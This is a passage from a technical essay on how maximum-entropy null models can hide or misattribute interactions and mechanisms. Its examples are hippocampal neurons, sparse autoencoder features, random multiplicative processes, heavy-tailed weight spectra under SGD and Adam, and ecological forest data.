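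They looked for cases where leakage could be large, so their results do not estimate how common interactions are in the hippocampus. For each of 40 output neurons, they picked inputs that tended to fire together with it and kept sets of three inputs only if all eight combinations were common enough to measure. This left 776 tables of eight probabilities each.

| Frequencies of the eight input combinations | Median share of the available information captured without interactions |
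|---|---|
| As recorded | 75% |
| Same firing rates, but independent inputs | 68% |
| All equally common | 46% |

The simple model captured at least half of the available information in 674 tables with the recorded frequencies. In 324 of these tables, it captured less than half when all combinations were equally common.

Two controls support this result. Safaai and Sabatini first fitted an additive response to each table, simulated the same number of observations from it, and repeated the analysis. None of the 13,480 simulated tables fell below half, so noise does not explain the drop. They then chose inputs without regard to the output and paired them with random output neurons. Of the 350 tables that the simple model fitted well, 74% fell below half, so how they chose the original inputs does not explain the drop either.

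The size of the effect depends heavily on the new frequencies. Making the inputs independent removes the correlations that cause the leakage derived above, and it lowers the median share by only 7 percentage points. Safaai and Sabatini treat independence as the more conservative test. Making all combinations equally common is a stress test, because it gives each one a weight of 12.5%, while the rarest combination in a typical table occurs in only 0.3% of time bins. The hippocampal result shows that the simple model succeeds partly because of which inputs occur, but it does not show that leakage accounts for most of that success. In the visual cortex, where the data allowed only two inputs at a time, the shares fell less, from 60% to 51% during natural images and from 65% to 58% during spontaneous activity.

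### Testing additivity directly

Reweighting can miss an interaction. If an output responds only when two inputs are both active, a sum of separate effects still reproduces two-thirds of the variance in x_1x_2 when all four combinations are equally common. A more direct test compares the log-odds L of the four combinations:

Δ = L(1,1) − L(1,0) − L(0,1) + L(0,0).

Δ is zero when there is no interaction, however often each combination occurs. In the selected CA1 tables, the median of the largest Δ was 2.44, meaning that two active inputs together changed the odds of firing by a factor of about 11 beyond their separate effects. The median in simulated additive tables was 0.44. Of the 674 tables that the simple model fitted well, 673 had a larger Δ than noise would plausibly produce, including nearly all of those that passed the reweighting test.

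This is good evidence that the responses in these tables are not additive, but it does not show that the output neuron combines its inputs in a complicated way. Each table includes three inputs and averages over all the other neurons. Averaging over an unrecorded input can make Δ nonzero even if the neuron adds all its inputs, because log-odds do not average linearly.

Both tests also depend on what the researchers record. Dehghani gives an example of a neuron with two branches, each with three inputs. The output fires with probability 0.06, plus 0.40 for every branch whose three inputs are all active. A model without interactions captures 55% of the information in the six inputs. If the recording contains only the number of active inputs on each branch, capped at two, the model captures 96% of the available information, but only because that information has fallen from 0.157 to 0.029 bits.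 The recording no longer distinguishes two active inputs from three, even though only three raise the firing probability. Dehghani uses the term "denominator trap" for the mistake of treating such a high share as evidence of a simple mechanism. The original study's figures avoid this trap because they are shares of the output's total entropy, but they still cannot show how a neuron computes at a finer scale.

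### Intervening

When two mechanisms make the same predictions for all the recorded inputs, researchers need new inputs or additional knowledge about the system to tell them apart. In *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight*, Calleja-Solanas, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2026) simulated a predator, its prey and a competitor of the prey, with some effects that depended on two species at once. Even with noise-free data, a model with only pairwise effects reproduced the populations almost perfectly (correlations of about 0.99), but it wrongly made the competitor a predator of the original predator. Someone who used that model to decide which species to remove could make a serious mistake. In a similar community with slightly different parameters, the pairwise model failed visibly.

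Interventions are easier in artificial networks than in brains or ecosystems, because researchers can switch any unit on or off and run the same input again. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests additivity this way, keeping different subsets of a group of SAE features active and measuring the network's behaviour each time. It calculates how much of the variation is left unexplained by the sum of the features' individual effects, and how much is still unexplained when pairwise effects are included. Because the researchers choose the subsets, they can break the correlations between features that cause leakage in ordinary text.

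### What carries over to SAE features

The formula (1 − 2p)·Cov(x_i, x_j) applies to any on-off variables, including whether SAE features fire. For a feature active on one token in 1,000, the factor (1 − 2p) is 0.998. If an analyst predicted a network's output from individual features, their separate weights would therefore include some of the effect of interactions between correlated features. The same derivation applies to an Ising model of features, in which the pair parameters J_ij could absorb interactions among three features. If such a model reproduced a power law in the combinations of features that fire together, three-way interactions could still have helped produce the power law.

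These are inferences from the mathematics, and no study seems to have measured how much leakage occurs in maximum-entropy models of SAE features. It may be small for most pairs, because leakage requires correlation and most features are probably only weakly correlated. It should be largest among related features, such as one for a city and one for its country. Modeling the strength of each feature instead of just whether it fires would probably not remove leakage, since strengths are also skewed, with many zeros and a few large values. Features on the current token could also absorb effects of earlier, related tokens.

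Researchers have tested a related problem in the SAEs themselves. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that if an SAE has no room for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into others that are correlated with it. They added new features to trained SAEs and measured how far the existing ones shifted along the new directions, compared with random directions. The effect was much stronger in small SAEs, but even with 65,536 features it did not disappear. Here the cause is the SAE's reconstruction error rather than a maximum-entropy fit, but in both cases something left out of a model changes the parts that remain. (SAE researchers use "feature absorption" for a different problem, in which a specific feature stops a more general one from firing.)

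Some evidence also suggests that SAE features interact. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of features to the step that reconstructs the activations. The learned products did not simply follow how often features occur together, and some had a clear meaning of their own. For example, the product of the features for "coffee" and "star" corresponded to Starbucks. In such contexts, an ordinary SAE typically activated broader or loosely related features.

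Observation and intervention can also disagree about individual features for simpler reasons. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a linear probe's prediction of a feature's effect with the effect of switching the feature off. In 29–37% of the cases examined on GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no effect, but switching the feature off had one. Almost none of these features fired on the last token, the only one the probe read, so the disagreement came from a gap in the measurement rather than leakage between features.

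### Rejecting a null and accepting it

The two possible outcomes of a test against a null model are not equally informative. If the data clearly contradict the null after the analyst has allowed for dependent observations, the constraints leave out some structure, but the rejection does not identify it. Because pairwise rules can also produce three-way signals, *Is higher-order physics different?* (2026) argues that a proposed group mechanism has to outperform a pairwise model with the same advantages, such as the same memory of past states.

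A good fit by the null shows only that adding structure would hardly improve predictions for inputs with the same distribution as those data. This is useful for describing a network's ordinary behaviour compactly. But the structure may still exist, and may matter a great deal when the inputs change or someone edits the network.

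## When the constraints do not fix the distribution

A maximum-entropy null model assumes that everything outside its constraints is as random as possible, but a real process need not behave that way. The assumption holds well for small groups of recorded neurons, but it fails for simple processes in which each step depends on the last. Each step also depends on the last when a network is trained.

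### Maximum entropy against random models

Ferrari, Obuchi and Mora (2016), in *Random versus maximum entropy models of neural population activity*, tested the assumption on a recording of 40 salamander ganglion cells. They had enough data to estimate the probability of every firing pattern in groups of up to eight cells. They compared the pairwise maximum-entropy model with models drawn at random from all models that match the same firing rates and pair correlations. For eight cells, these constraints leave the distribution with 219 free parameters.

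In groups of seven cells, the maximum-entropy model was closer to the data, by KL divergence, than almost every random model. The average of all the random models did better, but it was still further from the data than the maximum-entropy model in all 200 groups of eight cells. In smaller groups, the average was closer in a sizeable share of cases. Those groups had stronger correlations, and the maximum-entropy model predicted too many cases of three cells firing together.

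The random models are a weak baseline, though, when cells rarely fire. Suppose two cells each fire in 2% of bins and the analyst fixes only these rates. The cells could fire together in anything from 0% to 2% of bins. In the average random model they do so in 1% of bins, a correlation of 0.49. Maximum entropy makes the cells independent, so they fire together in 0.04% of bins. Most pairs of retinal cells are nearly independent, so maximum entropy starts much closer to the truth. Its success shows that this recording has little structure beyond the pairs, but other data may have more. Drawing models uniformly also doesn't show which distributions real processes tend to produce.

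### A walker that can only go down

Corominas-Murtra, Hanel and Thurner (2014), in *Understanding scaling through history-dependent processes with collapsing sample space*, describe a process that always produces Zipf's law. A walker starts on one of N numbered states, all equally likely. It then keeps jumping to lower states, each with equal probability, until it reaches state 1. They call this a sample-space-reducing process because the walker has fewer options after every jump.

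The walker visits state i with probability 1/i. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues prove this by induction, but there is a shorter argument. The first jump that lands on state i or below starts from above i, so it is equally likely to land on any of the states 1 to i. It therefore lands on i with probability 1/i. If it lands lower, the walker can never reach i.

With 10,000 states, a run visits 9.8 states on average, and state 1 receives about 10% of all visits. The average state number, weighted by visits, is 1,022. A maximum-entropy null model that fixes this average is close to an exponential distribution, and it assigns state 1 about a hundredth of its true share.

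An analyst could instead fix the average logarithm of the state number at its measured value, 4.33. The maximum-entropy distribution would then be exactly 1/i. However, the rules of the process don't involve a logarithm, and the constraint does not predict what happens when the process changes. Suppose the walker follows the downward rule with probability λ and otherwise jumps to any of the N states. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues show that visits then fall as i^(−λ), so α = 1 + 1/λ. This exponent follows from λ alone, but an analyst using the null model would have to measure the average logarithm again to obtain it.

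They apply the idea to sentences, in which each word narrows the choice of the next. The most common words in Darwin's *Origin of Species* have a rank exponent of about 0.9, from which they conclude that about 90% of consecutive word pairs narrow the choice. But they took this fraction, λ, from the slope of the rank plot, so the match is not independent evidence that sentences form this way. *Continuous sample space reducing stochastic process* (2025) notes that variants of the process can produce other exponents and distributions that are not power laws, so a fit to one rank plot is even weaker evidence.

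### Repeated random multiplication

Random multiplication can also produce a power law. In a Kesten process, a quantity x changes at each step to ax + b, where a and b are positive random numbers drawn afresh each time. If ln a is negative on average, x usually shrinks, but adding b keeps it from reaching zero. Occasionally, several values of a above 1 occur in a row. Longer runs multiply x by exponentially more but are exponentially rarer, and together these effects produce a power law.

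The exponent follows from requiring that a step leave the distribution unchanged. Suppose the probability that x exceeds a large value t is Ct^(−s). The addition b hardly matters at that size, so the next value exceeds t if x exceeds t/a. Averaging over a gives

E[C(t/a)^(−s)] = Ct^(−s) E[a^s].

This equals Ct^(−s) only if E[a^s] = 1. If ln a is normal with mean −0.1 and variance 0.1, then E[a^s] = exp(−0.1s + 0.05s²), which equals 1 at s = 2. The density exponent is therefore α = 1 + s = 3, and the variance of x is infinite.

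The variable x can have a heavy tail even when a and b are both bounded. *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* simulates a case in which a is uniformly distributed between 0.48 and 1.48 and b lies between 0 and 1. Solving E[a^s] = 1 for this case gives a tail exponent of s = 1.47.

As before, an analyst could measure ⟨ln x⟩ in the tail afterwards and recover the power law by maximum entropy. If the variance of ln a then doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, s would fall from 2 to 1, and the analyst could not have predicted this from the old value of ⟨ln x⟩.

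### Stochastic gradient descent as a Kesten process

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a network's weights using the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. With a single weight w, one example (x, y) per batch, squared error and learning rate η, the update is

w → (1 − ηx²)w + ηxy.

This has the form of a Kesten process, except that the multiplier can be negative, so the condition becomes E[|1 − ηx²|^s] = 1. If x is standard normal, E[(1 − ηx²)²] = 1 − 2η + 3η², which equals 1 at η = 2/3. The condition therefore gives s = 2 at that learning rate, even though the inputs have light tails.

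Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, proved that in linear regression with a constant learning rate, the weights settle into a heavy-tailed distribution whenever the inputs can take any value. They extended the result to a wide class of losses and optimisers, though with less precise exponents. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, worked out the critical learning rate for regression on d independent Gaussian inputs of variance σ² with batches of size b:

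η_crit = 2b / (σ²(d + b + 1)).

Above this rate, s is below 2 and the variance is infinite. With d = 100, σ = 1 and b = 5, the critical rate is 0.094, and with b = 20 it is 0.33. They also proved that larger batches make the tail lighter and that higher learning rates and more inputs make it heavier.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues confirmed these trends in simulated regressions and measured s in image classifiers. In small fully connected networks, s fell in every layer as η/b rose. In an 11-layer VGG network, it fell in layers 2 to 8, while layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian.

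The evidence from networks is weaker than the evidence from regression. For regression, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues repeated each run 1,600 times. Doing this for networks required too much computation, so they averaged each weight over the last 1,000 steps of a run and treated all the weights in a layer as independent draws from one distribution. Weights with different variances can look heavy-tailed when pooled, even if each one is Gaussian. They also used batches of at most 10 examples and a constant learning rate, which is unusual in practice.

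### Is the gradient noise itself heavy-tailed?

A separate debate concerns gradient noise, the difference between the gradient on one batch and the gradient on all the data. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) reported that this noise is heavy-tailed in every setting tested and modelled it with infinite-variance distributions.

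In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) traced much of the disagreement to differences in what researchers pool. They froze a small image classifier with 62,006 parameters and computed its gradient on thousands of batches of 100 examples. The results below are for an untrained network on CIFAR-10.

| Values tested together | Power law not rejected | Gaussian not rejected |
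|---|---|---|
| All parameters, one batch | 81.8% of batches | 0.3% of batches |
| One parameter, all batches | 0% of parameters | 66.8% of parameters |

Only the second row describes noise from the choice of batch. The heavy tail in the first row comes mainly from differences in scale between parameters. Xie and colleagues argue that the earlier evidence for heavy tails was of this kind.

Even so, the noise is not simply Gaussian. The test should accept about 95% of parameters if their noise is Gaussian, but it accepted far fewer, even with batches of 1,000. Tests of this kind can also wrongly accept noise as Gaussian. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) found that a standard test passed some samples in which every value was the same. *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2019) tested the noise along random directions instead of in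 single parameters. The noise along each direction is a sum over many parameters, so it can look more Gaussian than the noise in each parameter.

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reported heavy-tailed noise in a small language model. It estimated the tail with the method of Şimşekli and colleagues, so the objection about pooling may apply there too.

The Kesten route does not depend on whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) points out that light-tailed gradient noise is compatible with heavy-tailed weights, because the multiplication creates the tail. The route does require the noise to grow with the distance from the minimum. The language-model study supports this part of the theory, since it found that the size of the noise rose in proportion to the size of the gradient.

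### Heavy-tailed weights and heavy-tailed spectra

In the regression theory, the distribution of the weights has the same s in every direction, including that of each single weight, so it predicts heavy-tailed entries. Trained weight matrices mostly lack these. Hodgkinson and colleagues count this against the Kesten route as an explanation of weight spectra. They add that the effect, as studied so far, seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

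The mismatch does not quite refute the theory, because the theory describes how one weight varies over many steps or many runs, whereas a histogram of a trained matrix shows many weights at one step. If random multiplication scaled all the weights by the same factor at each step, each weight would have a heavy-tailed history, yet the histogram at any moment could still look Gaussian. But the spectrum would also keep its shape, so this version of the theory could not explain a heavy-tailed spectrum. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, as is common, could also remove heavy tails that were present earlier.

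Random multiplication might act on the eigenvalues directly, without making single entries heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and Mahoney left this as an open problem, and Hodgkinson and colleagues still described it as open in 2025. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derived equations for the singular values under noise that is equally strong in all directions. With a simplified pull from the loss, the eigenvalues x of WᵀW for an m-by-n matrix settle into a density proportional to

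x^((m−n−1)/4) exp(−cx),

where c is a constant. Olsen and colleagues say this has a power-law tail, but the exponential factor makes the tail light. In their experiment, the fitted curve predicted far too few large singular values. They blame the assumption of equal noise in all directions, which is plausible, but their theory does not yet produce the observed tail.

### Constraints on paths

Defenders of maximum entropy can reply that these processes show only that the analyst constrained the wrong quantities. Jaynes proposed an extension called maximum caliber, which maximises the entropy of the distribution over whole paths instead of single states. The analyst fixes averages of quantities measured along the path, and the general maximum-entropy formula then gives the probability of each path.

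This works well for the Kesten process. Suppose the analyst records the multipliers and fixes the mean and variance of ln a. With equal reference weights in ln a, maximum caliber makes the multipliers independent and log-normal. The tail exponent of x is then −2 times the mean of ln a divided by its variance, which gives an exponent of 2 in the example above. This is a real prediction because the analyst never looked at the distribution of x.

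The prediction can also fail in an informative way. For multipliers spread evenly between 0.48 and 1.48, ln a has mean −0.067 and variance 0.099, so the predicted s is 1.36 instead of the true 1.47. The mean and variance explain most of the exponent, and the error comes from the shape of the distribution of ln a, which the analyst could measure next.

The downward walker is a harder case. If the analyst knows only that the walker never goes up and always ends at state 1, there are 2^(N−1) possible paths. Maximum caliber with equal reference weights makes them all equally likely, so the walker visits every state above the first with probability ½. Fixing the average number of visits per run lowers this probability equally for all of them. To get a visit probability of 1/i for state i, the analyst has to apply the logarithmic constraint again, this time to paths, by fixing the average of Σ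 ln(j − 1) over the visited states j above 1.

Alternatively, the analyst can maximise the entropy of each jump separately, given the current state. Every lower state is then equally likely, and Zipf's law follows without a logarithmic constraint. Both versions make the walker "as random as possible", but they give different probabilities for nearly every state. An analyst who knows the walker's jump rule can pick the right version, but that choice builds the mechanism into the null model.

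### A test in forests

Ecologists have tried the same approach on real communities. The Maximum Entropy Theory of Ecology (METE) uses a few totals for a community, including its number of species, number of individuals and total energy use, to predict how these are distributed. *A strong test of the Maximum Entropy Theory of Ecology* (2013) compared four of its predictions with data from forest plots.

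| Pattern | R² |
|---|---|
| How many individuals each species has | 0.96 |
| How large the individuals are, over all species | 0.89 |
| How large the individuals are within each species | 0.15 |
| How a species' average size relates to its abundance | −2.24 |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than using the average of the data. Both failures concern how size varies between and within species, which the totals do not determine. They suggest where a constraint is missing but do not identify it. A researcher who had checked only the first two patterns would have concluded that the totals were enough.

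The totals also carry no information about a community's past. If a mature forest and one recovering from a fire have the same totals, they get the same predicted size distribution. If their actual distributions differ, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them, and measuring the same totals more carefully would not fix this.

*Reinterpreting Maximum Entropy in Ecology* (2017) draws a practical rule from such cases. The analyst gives the maximum-entropy model exactly the data needed to fit the mechanistic model's parameters, then compares their predictions. If the mechanistic model predicts worse, there was no point in modelling the mechanism. For SGD, a Kesten model that uses the mean and variance of ln a should be compared with a null that uses the same two numbers, so that the Kesten model cannot predict better merely because it has more information.

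### Changing the history of a network

If two networks agree on every constraint but were trained differently, and their tails differ, then the constraints do not determine the tail. The optimiser is an obvious thing to vary. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) used three optimisers to train a small network to imitate a fixed function. Gradient descent on the full dataset left the spectrum of the weights unchanged, SGD added one large eigenvalue, and Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, produced a heavy tail.

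This result fits poorly with the Kesten route, because an optimiser expected to make the weights less heavy-tailed produced the heaviest-tailed spectrum. Hodgkinson and Mahoney suggest that Adam can dampen heavy-tailed fluctuations, and Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues found that RMSProp, a related optimiser, made the weights in their regressions nearly Gaussian. But the three runs also differed in learning rate and test error, and two of them in batch size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training history. A cleaner experiment would compare checkpoints with the same loss and the same sum of squared weights in every row and column.

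Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*. They removed gradient noise by training a two-layer network on all its data at every step. With a large enough learning rate, the first step created one large eigenvalue, and the spectrum became heavy-tailed within about ten steps. Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for a heavy-tailed spectrum, at least in small networks with very large steps.

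Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, followed the same kind of network across checkpoints in 330 runs. The heavy tail appeared sooner when the first step created a larger gap between the top eigenvalue and the rest, and later in networks with more inputs. When a run ends without a heavy tail, Liu treats the tail as appearing later, if at all. Dropping such runs would bias the results towards fast cases.

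Adam reached Liu's criterion but plain gradient descent never did, whereas the earlier study, which Liu co-wrote, found heavy tails with both. The difference may come from the learning rates or from the criterion. The criterion is also loose, because it allows a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of up to 0.35 from a power law, while even 50 independent draws from a true power law would rarely be more than 0.2 away. It therefore detects broad spectra in general rather than power laws specifically.

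The theory is also incomplete. Liu proves that Adam by itself does not spread a large eigenvalue into a tail, because if every gradient has the same simple structure, the updates have it too. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves that a heavy tail emerges in an idealised Gaussian setting, but does not claim this for gradients in general.

Changing the order of the data could show whether the tail comes from noise or learning. Researchers could start several runs from the same weights, train them on the same batches in different orders, and compare the directions that belong to the largest eigenvalues. Those directions should differ from run to run if random multiplication produces the tail, and mostly agree if the tail holds what the network has learned. In the experiment with three optimisers, the top 100 directions under Adam lined up with those of the function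 the network was imitating. This favours the learning explanation, but the experiment did not vary the order of the data.

At each checkpoint, the analyst should also remeasure the constraints, rebuild the null model and record how much of the spectrum it leaves unexplained. This remainder would stay flat if the tail grew only because the row and column sums had changed. If the remainder jumps while those sums stay steady, the analyst should look for a mechanism in the training steps around the jump.
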